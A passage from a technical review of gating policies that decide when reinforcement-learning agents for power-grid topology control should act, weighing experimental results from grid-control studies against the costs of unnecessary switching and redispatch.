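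MINT's results also give reasons for caution. One of its five training runs on the robot collapsed, scoring −399 while the others scored above 2,100. The diabetes test covered only one virtual patient and one pattern of meals. Two rival methods that penalized actions kept that patient in range only 11 to 12% of the time, because they gave too little insulin. Mguni and colleagues point out that ordinary PPO did almost as badly, so the training algorithm may have contributed more to the failure than the penalty did. Still, the failure resembles that of the lazy agent whose charge for acting was too high.

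None of these experiments involved infrastructure. They also didn't include a hand-set threshold for comparison, so they are evidence that making a separate decision about when to act works better than not making one, but not that a learned boundary works better than a sensible fixed one.

### Paying a grid agent to do nothing

The simplest way to apply the idea to a grid is to add a bonus for inaction to the reward, but this is rare. In the table of reward functions in van der Sar and colleagues' survey, the example is LJNAgent, from 2024. It uses the familiar reward based on the maximum loading (2 − ρ_max when ρ_max is below 0.95, and 2 − 2ρ_max otherwise) and adds 4.0 whenever the agent does nothing. A blackout or an illegal action scores −10.

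A bonus of 4 for doing nothing is equivalent to adding 4 to the reward at every step and subtracting 4 for every action. This penalty is large compared with the rest of the reward. Lowering a line's loading from 1.10 to 0.80 raises the loading reward from −0.2 to 1.2, a gain of 1.4 per step, so the action makes up for the penalty after three steps. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.80 gains only 0.1 per step, so the action needs 40 steps, or more than three hours. Both figures ignore discounting. The agent therefore has a reason to relieve an overload at once and to leave moderate loadings alone.

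Rewarding the agent for each step in which it does nothing discourages action, but it also makes survival more valuable, because a blackout ends all later rewards. A designer who wanted only to discourage action would penalize each action instead.

Another agent in the survey, D3QN-2020, receives a higher reward the closer the grid is to its reference topology. This discourages changes too, but unlike a penalty on each action, it lowers the reward for as long as a change stays in place, so the agent also gains by undoing its earlier splits.

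### The top level that stayed a rule

In Manczak and colleagues' three-level agent, the lower two levels learn which substation to change and how, but the top level uses a loading threshold of 0.95 to determine whether to act. They suggest replacing that rule with a trained policy in future work.

Their results suggest why it would be hard. When they trained both lower levels together on a grid with line outages, some of the 12 training runs produced the best agents in the study, while the rest stayed at poor scores. Both levels received the same reward, so if the upper one picked a substation where nothing could help, the lower one was penalised too. The upper level also had to learn which substations to pick while the lower level's skill at using them kept changing. A learned top level would add a third policy to this arrangement.

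Later designs still used a loading threshold to decide when to act. Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Optimization*, gave each substation its own learning agent but kept the threshold. De Mol and colleagues (2025) and Dogoulis and Cordy (2026) kept it too. It remains unclear whether any other team has trained the level that decides when to act on a grid.

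Many grid agents already learn half of the decision, namely whether to act once the gate has called them. Manczak and colleagues include an explicit do-nothing action among the 106 that their agents can choose from, so an agent called at a loading of 0.96 may still do nothing. On the grid without outages, one agent changed the topology 11 times as often as another, although both had the same threshold and did well. Under a fixed gate, however, the agents can't learn to act before the loading reaches 0.95.

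### With and without a fixed gate

*RL2Grid* comes closest to a direct test of a fixed gate against none. Marchesini and colleagues, who include staff of RTE and other grid operators, trained agents with three standard algorithms on four grids. The plain agents chose an action at every step. Other agents had an "idle heuristic", a gate that did nothing while every line was below 0.95. The score is the average share of a simulated month that the grid survived:

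| Grid | DQN, without → with gate | PPO, without → with gate | SAC, without → with gate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 substations | 0.07 → 0.86 | 0.74 → 0.99 | 0.17 → 0.56 |
| 36 substations, with opponent | 0.04 → 0.14 | 0.06 → 0.17 | 0.01 → 0.10 |
| 118 substations | 0.06 → 0.17 | 0.07 → 0.13 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| 118 substations, with opponent and batteries | 0.07 → 0.19 | 0.04 → 0.18 | 0.01 → 0.15 |

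The gate helped in all 12 comparisons, even though the agents with heuristics completed considerably fewer training steps within the 48-hour limit on each run. On the larger grids, even the agents with a gate lasted less than six days on average. A second heuristic, which also restored the original topology in calm periods, did better than the idle gate in all nine comparisons on those grids but worse on the smallest one.

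This is strong evidence against letting a standard agent work out the timing unaided. It is weaker evidence against the fourth view, because the plain agents had neither a reward penalty for topology actions nor a separate timing policy, the two features that its supporters recommend. Marchesini and colleagues also describe their 50 actions as switching lines and moving elements between busbars. If doing nothing was not one of those actions, the plain agents may have been forced to intervene on a healthy grid. A fairer test would compare a fixed gate with a lazy agent and with a separate timing policy on the same grid.

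PPO on the smallest grid was the only agent that did reasonably well without a gate, surviving 74% of the month. An agent can therefore learn a good deal about restraint on a small grid, but the other 11 results suggest that agents usually don't.

### Too many calm steps

The most practical objection is that the agent rarely needs to act. The greedy agent of de Jong and colleagues acted in only about 0.3% of time steps when there were no outages. A network trained to copy its timing could match it about 99.7% of the time in those conditions by never acting. An agent that learns by trial and error has a related problem, because most of its early experiments disturb a grid that was fine. For this reason, Van der Sar and colleagues warn that a low activation threshold harms training.

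LICRA partly addresses this by storing every step in the timing policy's memory but only steps with an action in the action policy's memory. Calm hours can therefore dominate the training data for the yes-or-no decision to act, but not for the much harder choice among thousands of substation arrangements. Another technique, prioritized experience replay, more often replays the steps whose outcomes differed most from the neural network's predictions. Several agents in the survey use it, though with a fixed gate.

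A designer could also narrow the range in which the agent has to learn when to act. A rule could keep the agent idle when no line is above 0.60, so the timing policy would decide only above that level. This brings back a hand-set boundary, but it can be far enough from any plausible danger that it needs no fine tuning.

### Can anyone certify a learned boundary?

An investigator can check a loading gate by hand from a log. A learned gate is harder to check because its boundary is spread across the weights of a neural network, and a small change in the input could move a state from one side to the other. The mathematical guarantees don't cover the agents that produced the scores above, which used neural networks. The convergence proof for MINT applies when the program keeps a table with a separate value for every state and action, and the one for LICRA extends only to simple linear approximations.

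Jacq and colleagues argue that learned timing makes an agent easier to understand, because an expert can review the states in which it took control and judge whether they were important. This works well for Breakout, where anyone can see the ball approaching the paddle. On a grid with 186 lines, an engineer would need far longer to judge one state, and the review would still omit every state in which the agent wrongly stayed idle.

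A more promising reply is to limit what the learned part can do:

> hₜ = 1 if the timing policy chooses to act or ρ_max at time t is at least 0.95; otherwise hₜ = 0

The timing policy can now call the agent earlier than the threshold would, but never later. An auditor no longer has to prove that the policy catches every dangerous loading, because the threshold still does that. In the state where a line is at 0.97 and no action helps, calling the agent does little harm because it can choose to do nothing. The agent could still take unnecessary or harmful actions at low loadings, but checking each proposed action could reduce that risk.

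### Mistakes that leave no trace

An agent's needless switching action appears in the log, where an operator can question it, but a failure to act at 0.85 looks like any other step in which the agent did nothing. If no outage follows that afternoon, nobody learns that the grid was exposed, and if a line overloads an hour later, high demand looks like the cause.

The same problem affects training. Once an agent has stopped acting at 0.85, it collects no new evidence about what an action there would achieve, so an estimate that is too low can go uncorrected. Training programs therefore make agents try some actions at random, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a live grid.

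A fixed threshold also causes silent mistakes, and it repeats them every time the same state comes up, but an engineer knows to look for them below the threshold. For a learned boundary, engineers can use a simulator to find some of the mistakes. An operator could take states from a recorded day in which the agent stayed idle and run each one forward twice, once with inaction and once with the best available action, then repeat both runs with different outages. The difference between the two averages estimates the lazy-gap without relying on the agent's own network. The agent was probably wrong to stay idle in states where this estimate is well above the charge for acting.

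## Does acting earlier help? What the experiments show

The four views disagree about when a gate should call the agent. Researchers can settle part of this disagreement in a simulator by running the same agent with several gates, from early to late, and counting the blackouts. Van der Sar and colleagues ran this test as part of their survey, and the agents that acted earlier did worse. Other experiments seem to show the opposite, but their controllers also differed in how they chose actions.

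### Sixteen combinations of thresholds

The agents in the survey's test learned with PPO, the training algorithm that L2RPN teams have used most often. They worked on the 14-substation grid, chose from 133 substation arrangements, and had to keep the grid running for four weeks. Van der Sar and colleagues trained agents with activation thresholds of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, with five training runs for each, and tested every agent at all four thresholds. This separates the effect of what the agent has learned from the effect of when the gate activates it, which most studies change together.

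Without an opponent, the agents completed these shares of the test episodes:

| Threshold in use | Trained at 0.80 | Trained at 0.90 | Trained at 0.95 | Trained at 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 13.0% | 10.8% | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.90 | 56.8% | 46.6% | 42.4% | 32.0% |
| 0.95 | 64.6% | 74.6% | 78.6% | 73.8% |
| 0.99 | 60.6% | 75.6% | 91.6% | 92.6% |

Each column uses the same trained networks, so differences within a column must come from the gate. The agents trained at 0.95 completed 1.8% of episodes when the gate activated them at 0.80, and 91.6% when it activated them later, at 0.99.

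Unfamiliar states explain some of this, since an agent trained at 0.95 has rarely seen a grid whose busiest line is at 0.82. But they can't explain all of it, because the agents trained at 0.80 had seen such states throughout training and still completed only 13.0% of episodes with a gate at 0.80, compared with 64.6% at 0.95. These agents were also the exception to the trend, doing slightly worse at 0.99 than at 0.95.

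Some of the early actions must have been harmful, not just useless. A controller that never acted survived 20.9% of the time steps on average, while the agents trained at 0.99 survived 17.8% when the gate activated them at 0.80. Those agents did complete a few episodes, however, which the inactive controller never did.

The amount of training may also explain the difference. Each agent trained for 100,000 calls, and a higher threshold triggers fewer calls per simulated week, so the high-threshold agents trained over more simulated weeks and for longer. Van der Sar and colleagues repeated the training with equal time for every agent, and the agents trained at 0.80 still didn't catch up with the high-threshold agents.

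The set-up of this test favours a late gate in two ways. First, the agents could only switch, which works within one step, so an agent called at 0.99 usually still had time. A slower remedy such as redispatch would need an earlier call. Second, the agents had no rule for restoring the original layout, so a substation split too early stayed split until the agent itself undid the change, possibly for weeks.

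The survey recommends a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99. Its authors expect performance to drop at some threshold above 1.0, because lines would then start to trip before the agent acted, but they didn't test this.

### The same test with an opponent

An opponent that cuts lines should favour early action, since an agent can prepare for an outage only before it happens. Van der Sar and colleagues expected this too, and their results went the other way. No agent completed a single episode, so the useful measure is the share of time steps survived. For agents that had also trained against the opponent, it was:

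| Threshold in use | Trained at 0.80 | Trained at 0.90 | Trained at 0.95 | Trained at 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.7% | 2.8% |
| 0.90 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| 0.95 | 3.8% | 5.4% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
| 0.99 | 5.3% | 5.9% | 6.5% | 7.0% |

The trend is as regular as before, but the range is small. The best result was 7.0% of the four weeks, or about two days, while doing nothing lasted 1.9%, or about 13 hours.

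The trend is weaker among agents that trained without an opponent and faced one only in the test. A later gate still did at least as well, but training with a high threshold no longer helped. Agents trained at 0.99 survived 4.68% of steps with a gate at 0.95 and 4.75% with a gate at 0.99, a difference of less than half an hour. With the gate at 0.99, agents trained at 0.80 survived longest, at 5.49% of steps.

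These results are little help in judging preparation for outages, because the opponent was too strong. No agent kept the grid running for more than days, so the test mostly measured how long agents could delay failure. The survey acknowledges that agents struggle in this setting and suggests repeating the runs with a more balanced opponent, citing de Jong and colleagues, who let their opponent attack only lines whose loss the grid could usually survive.

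A lower loading threshold is also a crude way to prepare for an outage, because it often calls the agent in the wrong states. A gate at 0.80 would still miss the danger in the earlier example of two parallel lines at 60 MW, and it would call the agent on other grids where one busy line poses no wider risk. Training also didn't teach the agents to prepare for an outage, because their reward measured the spare capacity on the lines at each step and not what would remain after a failure.

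### A weak agent gets more chances to do harm

A low threshold gives the agent more warning but also more chances to make a wrong decision. Which effect is larger depends on the agent.

Suppose a gate with a high threshold calls the agent 20 times a week, but in one week out of ten the call comes too late to save the grid. A gate with a low threshold calls it 200 times and is never too late. If each call carries an independent probability q of a fatal mistake, then

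> chance of surviving the week, late gate = 0.9 × (1 − q)²⁰
>
> chance of surviving the week, early gate = (1 − q)²⁰⁰

| Fatal mistakes | Late gate | Early gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 calls | 74% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 calls | 88% | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 calls | 90% | 98% |

The two gates are equally good when the agent makes about one fatal mistake in 1,700 calls. An agent should start early only if its fatal mistakes are rarer than that. An experimenter who tested only the agent in the top row would conclude that acting early is dangerous, although early calls remove a risk in all three rows.

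The survey includes a partial check on this. After testing each design choice separately, van der Sar and colleagues combined the best settings in one stronger agent, called Rainbow, and then changed the settings back one at a time. Without an opponent, Rainbow completed 94.0% of episodes with its threshold at 0.99 and 96.3% with the threshold back at 0.95. Rainbow therefore gained nothing from the higher threshold, although the basic agent had gained 14 points from it. With the higher threshold, Rainbow's grid also had an overloaded line in 0.013% of steps, about four times the 0.003% with the lower one.

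We would expect this if a late gate mainly protects the grid from a poor agent. It isn't proof, because Rainbow differs from the basic agent in several ways, including a rule that restores the original layout. Against the opponent, Rainbow still survived longer with the later gate, lasting 8.6% of steps compared with 7.7% with the earlier one.

With a threshold of 0.95, a greedy agent that simulates all 133 actions at each call completed every episode when there was no opponent and survived 9.0% of steps when there was one. It did better on both measures than every PPO agent in the survey, including those with a gate at 0.99. Choosing better actions therefore helped more than waiting longer. The survey doesn't report the greedy agent's results at other thresholds, so it doesn't show whether a competent agent benefits from acting earlier.

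### HUGO: looking for a sturdier layout before the emergency

*HUGO* provides the best evidence for acting early. Its agent divides the work by loading:

| Maximum loading | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| Above 0.95 | A learned agent proposes single substation changes |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | A search looks for a better layout of the whole grid |
| 0.80 to 0.85 | Nothing |
| Below 0.80 | A fixed rule restores the original layout where possible |

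The search between 0.85 and 0.95 is the new part. Most agents judge one substation change at a time by its immediate effect, and a series of such changes can leave the grid in a fragile layout. *HUGO* instead starts from 500 "target topologies", complete layouts that seem to be robust. These are the layouts that a greedy agent left unchanged for the most steps across many training scenarios. The step count is only a rough guide to robustness, since a layout also scores well if the agent happens to reach it before a quiet night.

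While the grid is running, the search works as follows:

1. For each target topology, the program works out which substations would have to change.
2. It simulates all those changes at once.
3. If a target would bring the maximum loading below 0.85, the program stores the changes needed to reach it.
4. It carries them out one substation at a time, in an order based on their predicted effect.

The test used the 118-substation grid of the 2022 competition, with 52 one-week scenarios and 20 random seeds. Scores are on the competition's scale, where completing every week earns 80:

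| Agent | Mean score | Median steps survived, out of 2,016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learned agent, called above 0.95 | 37.13 | 988 |
| Learned agent, retrained and called above 0.85 | 33.07 | 806 |
| Target topologies from 0.85, learned agent above 0.95 | 41.26 | 1,232 |

Adding the search raised the score by 11% and the median survival time by about 20 hours. In a significance test, the probability of so large a difference in scores arising by chance was about 0.2%.

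The middle row serves as a control. Its agent also started at 0.85, but with ordinary substation changes, and it did worse than the agent that waited until 0.95. Starting early helped only when combined with a different kind of action. *HUGO* concludes that early interaction alone does not improve survival. The survey's results agree, though *HUGO* used a much larger grid and a different agent.

It remains unclear whether the early start was necessary. Finding out would require running the target-topology search only above 0.95. If it did just as well, the whole gain would come from better layouts. *HUGO* does report that the band from 0.85 to 0.95 gave the best results of those tried on the training scenarios, which suggests that timing contributed something.

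The search may have done so little harm because its layouts stayed close to the original. Most of the 50 layouts it used most often differ from the original at only one or two substations. An agent that makes one locally attractive change after another can end up much further from the original layout. The search could therefore act more often without leaving the grid in an unusual state.

### Preparing for a known outage

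The N-1 agent in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions* survived unplanned outages better than the greedy agent. It chose sturdier layouts, but it didn't start acting sooner, because the two agents share a gate. Its better survival is therefore not evidence for acting early.

Acting "early" can therefore mean acting at a lower loading, at 0.85 instead of 0.95, or acting before an outage, whatever the loading. The N-1 agent acted early only in the second sense. So far, the evidence for acting before an outage is considerably better than the evidence for a low loading threshold.

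The closest thing to a test of a contingency gate appeared in November 2026. During the hour before each planned line outage, the controller built by Krame Kadurha and colleagues simulates losing the line immediately. If the grid survives and no line exceeds 1.30 times its limit, the controller makes no special preparation. Otherwise, it rearranges the grid before the outage starts. Present loadings don't determine whether this check triggers an action, so it works like an N-1 gate for a single announced outage.

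Krame Kadurha and colleagues then switched off one component at a time and repeated the same 764 weeks. The controller completed 706 weeks with the outage check and 689 without it. The check changed the outcome in 29 weeks, of which 23 were completed only with it and 6 only without it. If the check had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 500 trials. The check led to action in only 68 of the weeks, so a gate that rarely opens can still improve results considerably.

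The team found that early preparation also depends on choosing a good layout. Simulating the outage under each possible layout and taking the one with the lowest predicted loading favoured layouts that failed later, because a one-step forecast doesn't show whether an overload will clear. The controller therefore prefers layouts that survived the same outage in earlier simulations, when it has a record of any.

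Starting even earlier didn't clearly help. Another component adjusts generation up to four hours before a planned outage. Completed weeks fell from 706 to 700 when it was switched off, a difference that could easily be chance.

The experiment doesn't settle whether a contingency gate helps. Switching off the check removes both the gate and the prepared layouts, so we can't tell which of them saved the 23 weeks. The experiment also tests the check only on outages announced in advance. The controller faced just 62 surprise outages in all 764 weeks because it kept lines disconnected to prevent attacks. With that tactic switched off, it faced 2,378. A test of a check for unannounced failures would need a number of surprise outages closer to 2,378.

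### Later, fewer or better chosen

Researchers tend to conflate the claims that an agent should act later, that it should act less often, and that it should choose better actions. Raising a threshold usually changes both when and how often the agent acts, and many experiments also change how it chooses its actions.

| Comparison | Gate | Way of choosing | Better result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
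| Same PPO agents, gate at 0.80 or 0.99 | Different | Same | Gate at 0.99 |
| Greedy agent or PPO agent, both at 0.95 | Same | Different | Greedy agent |
| N-1 agent or greedy agent, both at 0.97 | Same | Different | N-1 agent |
| *HUGO* with or without target topologies | Different | Different | With target topologies |
| Planned-outage check on or off | Different | Different | Check on |

Only the top row isolates the gate's effect, and it supports acting later for agents of modest quality. Rainbow's results without an opponent suggest that this advantage shrinks or disappears as agents improve.

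The evidence doesn't support a general rule that fewer actions are better. On days without outages, the N-1 agent took twice as many actions as the greedy agent and still completed slightly more days. In the survey, agents used 77 different actions with both thresholds at 0.80 and 14 with both at 0.99, but these figures don't show how often the agents acted.

Choosing better actions helped in both comparisons where the gate stayed the same, and a safeguard in the 2026 controller provides a third case. When a line is already overloaded and the planned action would not keep the grid running for the next 40 minutes in simulation, the controller looks for an alternative that lasts longer. This safeguard can't make the controller act earlier, since the overload has already begun. Removing it reduced the number of completed weeks from 706 to 688, a difference that would arise by chance about once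 in 70 trials.

### An experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment would hold the agent fixed and change only the gate. It should include at least these gates:

- loading thresholds of 0.80, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99;
- an N-1 gate;
- a random gate, which calls the agent as often as the N-1 gate does but at moments unrelated to the state of the grid.

Comparing the N-1 gate with the random gate would separate the effect of when the agent is called from the effect of how often it is called. If the N-1 gate did better, the benefit would have to come from calling the agent in the right states.

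The experiment should repeat all of this with agents of different skill, because a single agent can't show whether the best gate depends on skill. The greedy agent and the N-1 agent are good candidates because they have no training, so an early gate can't put them in states they never learned to handle. A PPO agent trained at every loading from about 0.60 upwards could represent weaker agents. All the agents should use the same rule to restore the original layout, at a loading low enough that the rule doesn't immediately undo their early actions.

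The opponent should cut lines that the grid can survive losing, so that preparation can make a difference. Its attacks should also follow a fixed timetable that no controller can influence. Krame Kadurha and colleagues point out that in the 2026 competition, the controller's actions affect which attacks take place, so two controllers can face different outages even with the same random seed. With a fixed timetable, every gate would face the same attacks in a given week, which would make the comparison fair.

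For every run, the experimenters should report survival, time spent with an overloaded line, and the number of actions that changed the grid. They should separately count the calls that ended in doing nothing. For each blackout, they should also record whether the gate had called the agent beforehand, because a blackout without any call suggests that the gate was at fault, while one after repeated calls suggests that the agent was at least partly at fault.

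If the 0.80 gate helped the N-1 agent and hurt the PPO agent, the survey's result would apply mostly to weak agents. If the N-1 gate beat every loading threshold, acting early would help as long as the gate tested for the right danger. If the N-1 agent did equally well with every gate, the simple 0.95 threshold would be good enough, and researchers could work on better actions instead.

None of this needs unusual computing power. The survey's greedy agent takes about 370 milliseconds to simulate 133 actions, or 2.8 milliseconds each. If simulating an outage takes as long as simulating one action, an N-1 gate that checks all 20 lines adds about 56 milliseconds to each step. Over 100 four-week episodes, the checks would take roughly 12.5 hours on one processor.

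## What an unnecessary action costs

A gate that opens early will sometimes call the agent when no action is needed. If the agent then does nothing, the call uses only computing time. If it acts, the cost can be anything from a few euros of wear on a switch to thousands of euros an hour in payments to power plants.

### Wear on the switches

A circuit breaker wears a little each time it opens and closes. IEC 62271-100, the international standard for high-voltage breakers, requires class M1 breakers to pass a mechanical endurance test of 2,000 operating cycles and class M2 breakers to pass one of 10,000.

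A sensible agent uses few of these cycles. The N-1 agent of de Jong and colleagues took 51,716 actions in about 28,000 simulated days, which is fewer than two a day across the whole grid. Even if every action put the same breaker through a full cycle, the breaker would take three years to reach 2,000 cycles and 15 to reach 10,000. A controller without enough hysteresis wears out equipment much faster. If it split a substation at one step and rejoined it at the next for six hours a day, the breaker would go through 36 cycles a day and pass 2,000 in eight weeks.

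If a breaker needed a 50,000-euro overhaul every 2,000 cycles, each cycle would cost 25 euros. Even ten times that would be small compared with the cost of redispatch.

### Getting back to the reference topology

An unnecessary split also requires at least two switching actions, because somebody has to undo it. Until they do, the grid runs in a layout that nobody planned. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024) explains that operators use forecasts to prepare remedies a day ahead. A remedy prepared for one layout may not suit another.

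The 2023 L2RPN competition entry from Artelys, an optimization company, had a separate component for returning the grid to normal. The component works in quiet periods, but also when one region needs a remedy, by searching for earlier changes in another region that it could undo at the same time.

An unusual layout can also waste energy, because the heat lost in a line rises with the square of the current. Two identical lines carrying 60 MW each lose half as much in total as one line carrying all 120 MW. Suppose a needless split at seven in the morning raises the grid's losses by 1 MW and stays in place for 20 hours. Generators must then supply an extra 20 MWh. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q4 2025 and the full year 2025* (2026) gives the average German wholesale price for 2025 as 89.32 euros per MWh. At that price, the extra energy costs about 1,800 euros, or 72 times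 the assumed cost of wear.

### Slots and attention

An action also limits what else the controller can do. According to van der Sar and colleagues, Grid2Op's limit on actions per step reflects how much operators and equipment can handle at once. Suppose an agent changes a substation at 12:00 and the rules lock it until 12:15. If a line overloads at 12:05 and only changing that substation again could relieve it, the agent must wait until 12:15, when the protection is about to trip the line.

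Human attention is limited too, as Google's data-centre operators found. A grid agent that made a suggestion every five minutes would make 288 a day, and an operator who spent one minute checking each would need nearly five hours. To address this problem, the organisers of the 2021 L2RPN competition gave agents a limited "attention budget" for alarms. Agents earned points for raising an alarm in good time before a blackout, and more for identifying the right area out of three.

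Real control rooms are already busy. At 9 a.m. on 11 February 2025, the four German transmission operators redispatched a record 27 GW, about 40% of total demand. Amprion (2026), one of the four, warns that such peaks make the system very complex to run.

Unnecessary recommendations also reduce operators' trust in the agent, and that loss is harder to quantify. If an agent recommends 20 actions in a week and 18 turn out to be unnecessary, an operator has good reason to take the next one less seriously, even though it may matter.

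### Redispatch payments

Redispatch has the best-documented costs. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German energy regulator, congestion management cost about 3.07 billion euros in 2025, almost 4% more than in 2024:

| Cost in 2025 | Million euros |
| --- | --- |
| Redispatch of conventional power plants | 1,176 |
| Compensation for curtailed renewable plants | 433 |
| Keeping reserve plants available, and other fixed costs | 952 |
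| Running reserve plants | 407 |
| Countertrading (power trades that relieve congestion) | 102 |

Avoiding a redispatch order doesn't reduce the fixed costs. Excluding those costs, operators paid about 2.12 billion euros for 30,319 GWh of measures, or 70 euros per MWh. This volume counts reductions and increases separately, so moving 100 MW of generation from one place to another for an hour counts as 200 MWh and costs about 14,000 euros on average.

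The cost of the same action also changes with the market. Operators curtailed almost exactly as much renewable power in 2025 as in 2024, but the compensation fell by 22%. Compensation depends partly on a subsidy that tops up the market price, and this subsidy shrank as the market price rose.

Congestion management costs fell to 784 million euros in the first quarter of 2026, 11% less than a year earlier, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Congestion management in Q1 2026* (2026). But they are expected to rise to 4.58 billion euros in 2027 and 4.87 billion in each year from 2029 to 2031, according to a forecast that the transmission operators must prepare every year (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

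### How the competitions price an action

Since 2020, the L2RPN competitions have scored agents on operating costs of roughly this form:

> cost of a week = energy lost in the lines + payments for redispatch and other flexibility + a charge for unserved demand after a blackout

The blackout charge covers demand from the collapse until the end of the week, so it outweighs everything else and is largest when the grid collapses early. Switching itself adds no charge, and Artelys describes the roughly 75,000 possible substation changes on the 2023 grid as free actions. An unnecessary substation split therefore lowers the score only if it raises losses or causes problems later.

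Artelys gave its agent a gate for economic reasons. A "parsimonious agent" leaves the grid alone unless there is congestion to resolve, so that the power plants can follow the cheapest schedule. The gate can be as simple as a threshold on current or forecast loading. When it opens, the agent tries switching first and pays for redispatch only if switching isn't enough.

The 2023 edition added carbon emissions to the agent's task. It used an electricity mix planned for France in 2035, and teams had to limit the extra emissions caused by their remedies. The score measured this indirectly, by how little renewable power the agent curtailed. A further score rewarded agents for warning operators when they would be unable to handle an outage in the next hour:

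| Team | Total | Operating cost | Renewables | Warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artelys | 64.96 | 61.52 | 85.10 | 61.13 |
| Second | 64.11 | 61.93 | 98.10 | 48.97 |
| Third | 60.82 | 59.44 | 90.14 | 46.55 |

Artelys reports this order, but van der Sar and colleagues list its entry second. The totals fit weights of 60% for operating cost, 15% for renewables and 25% for warnings. The second team did better on both cost and renewables, and Artelys ranked first only because of its warnings. If warnings were not scored and the weights were 80% for cost and 20% for renewables, the second team would have led by 69.2 to 66.2, so the ranking depends on how much weight the organisers give to useful warnings.

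The scores understate the drawbacks of frequent action because they leave out breaker wear, the time operators spend checking an action, and the cost of keeping reserve plants available, which was most of the 952 million euros in fixed costs in Germany. They also don't penalize switching that would make voltage harder to control on a real grid.

### When to pay in advance

An operator who is worried about an outage can act before it happens (preventive action) or only afterwards (corrective action). Preventive action costs c for every hour it stays in force, whether or not anything fails. Waiting does damage D only if the outage happens, with probability p in that hour, and the corrective action then fails, with probability q. On average, acting beforehand is cheaper if

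> c < p × q × D

As an illustration, let p be 0.0001 per hour (about one outage in 14 months), D be 50 million euros, and c be 2,000 euros per hour, which would pay for moving about 14 MW at the average German cost. Then p × D is 5,000 euros per hour, and the break-even value of q is 2,000 ÷ 5,000 = 0.4.

If corrective action works 95% of the time, waiting costs an expected 250 euros per hour, compared with 2,000 for acting beforehand. In the earlier example of two parallel lines loaded to 0.80, the surviving line trips before anyone can respond, so q is 1 and waiting costs 5,000 euros per hour. In that case, the operator should act beforehand.

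The answer is very sensitive to p and D, which nobody knows precisely. This table gives the break-even q for the same c:

| Chance of the outage per hour | D = 5 million euros | D = 50 million euros | D = 500 million euros |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00001 | Always wait | Always wait | 0.4 |
| 0.0001 | Always wait | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.004 |

If either estimate is ten times too low, the true break-even is 0.04, and a corrective action that fails 5% of the time is no longer reliable enough to justify waiting. If either is ten times too high, the operator should wait even if corrective action never works.

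Yearly averages can also mislead, because p and q tend to rise together. Suppose p is 0.005 and q is 0.5 in the 1% of hours that are stormy, and p is 0.00005 and q is 0.05 in all other hours. The averages are about 0.0001 and 0.055, which give an expected loss of about 270 euros per hour, so a gate that used them would wait. But the expected loss is 125,000 euros in a stormy hour and 125 euros in a calm one. A gate should therefore apply the rule using p and q for the present hour.

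The rule leaves out any harm the preventive action itself might do, and c is so small for switching that the rule seems to favour preparing for almost any outage. If one action in 10,000 caused a blackout, the expected loss per action would be 5,000 euros, which is 200 times the assumed wear. Locking the only useful substation for 15 minutes would add as much as 0.000025 × 50 million = 1,250 euros. The main cost of an unnecessary switching action by a learned agent is therefore probably the risk that the action is a bad one, which fits the finding that weak agents do worse with early gates.

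### The move to corrective operation

German operators are trying to reduce q enough to spend less on preventive redispatch. *Netzbooster in Kupferzell* (2020), the German government's answer to a parliamentary question, contrasts the strict N-1 criterion with a reactive approach, which operators call curative operation. This approach allows a short overload after an outage as long as fast equipment removes it.

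Curative operation uses the gap between a line's permanent and temporary limits, as Lukaschik (2022) shows in *Innovations in system operations up to 2030*. Suppose two identical parallel lines can each carry 100 MW permanently and 130 MW for a few minutes. Under preventive operation, they may carry only 100 MW together, because if one fails, the other must carry everything. Under curative operation, they may carry 130 MW together, provided that something takes 30 MW off the surviving line within those few minutes.

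Grid boosters are large batteries built for this job. After an outage, a battery on the far side of the bottleneck feeds in power while another installation on the near side absorbs the same amount or reduces generation. The booster at Kupferzell in southern Germany is designed to supply 250 MW for an hour, after which redispatch or other equipment takes over. The government put its planned cost at 188 million euros.

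All the projects with an earlier target date have slipped:

| Booster | Size | Earlier target | Target as of May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kupferzell | 250 MW | 2025 | 2027 |
| Audorf/Süd and Ottenhofen | 100 MW each | 2025 | 2029 |
| Bavarian Swabia, several sites | 250 MW in total | – | 2027 |

The 2025 dates come from EnBW's *Grid booster for the high voltage grid* and Energy-Storage.news' *Fluence bags second German 'Grid Booster' project, with TSO TenneT*. Construction at Kupferzell began in June 2024 (stadt+werk, *Airbag für das Stromnetz*, 2024), and in December 2025 TransnetBW's *Netzbooster Pilotanlage Kupferzell* still gave 2026 as the start date. The four transmission operators' development plan, *Netzentwicklungsplan Strom 2037 / 2045, Version 2025, 2. Entwurf* (2026), gives 2027 as the expected date for the first boosters. The plan already assumes some benefit from curative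 techniques that are still at the pilot stage.

The savings are uncertain. Amprion's *Innovation in der Systemführung macht das Netz stark für die Energiewende* (2022) announced that a research project with 17 partners had concluded that curative measures would noticeably reduce redispatch, but it gives no amount. TenneT (2026) reports that its two boosters proved economic in an analysis covering 2025 to 2040. They will not start operating until 2029, four years into that period.

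*H2REB* (2024), a presentation involving TransnetBW, gives a payback time of 18 years for the pilots and casts doubt on whether further boosters would pay for themselves, partly because the batteries would serve a single purpose. Ignoring interest, recovering 188 million euros in 18 years requires savings of about 10 million a year, or 0.3% of Germany's congestion costs in 2025.

For these savings to be safe, several things must work after an outage:

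1. The control system detects the outage and works out which line has failed.
2. Within seconds, the booster feeds in power and its counterpart removes the same amount. If only one of them responds, generation and demand no longer match.
3. The protection tolerates the temporary overload long enough for the remedy to take effect.
4. Other plants take over before the battery is empty, and the operator then recharges it for the next outage.

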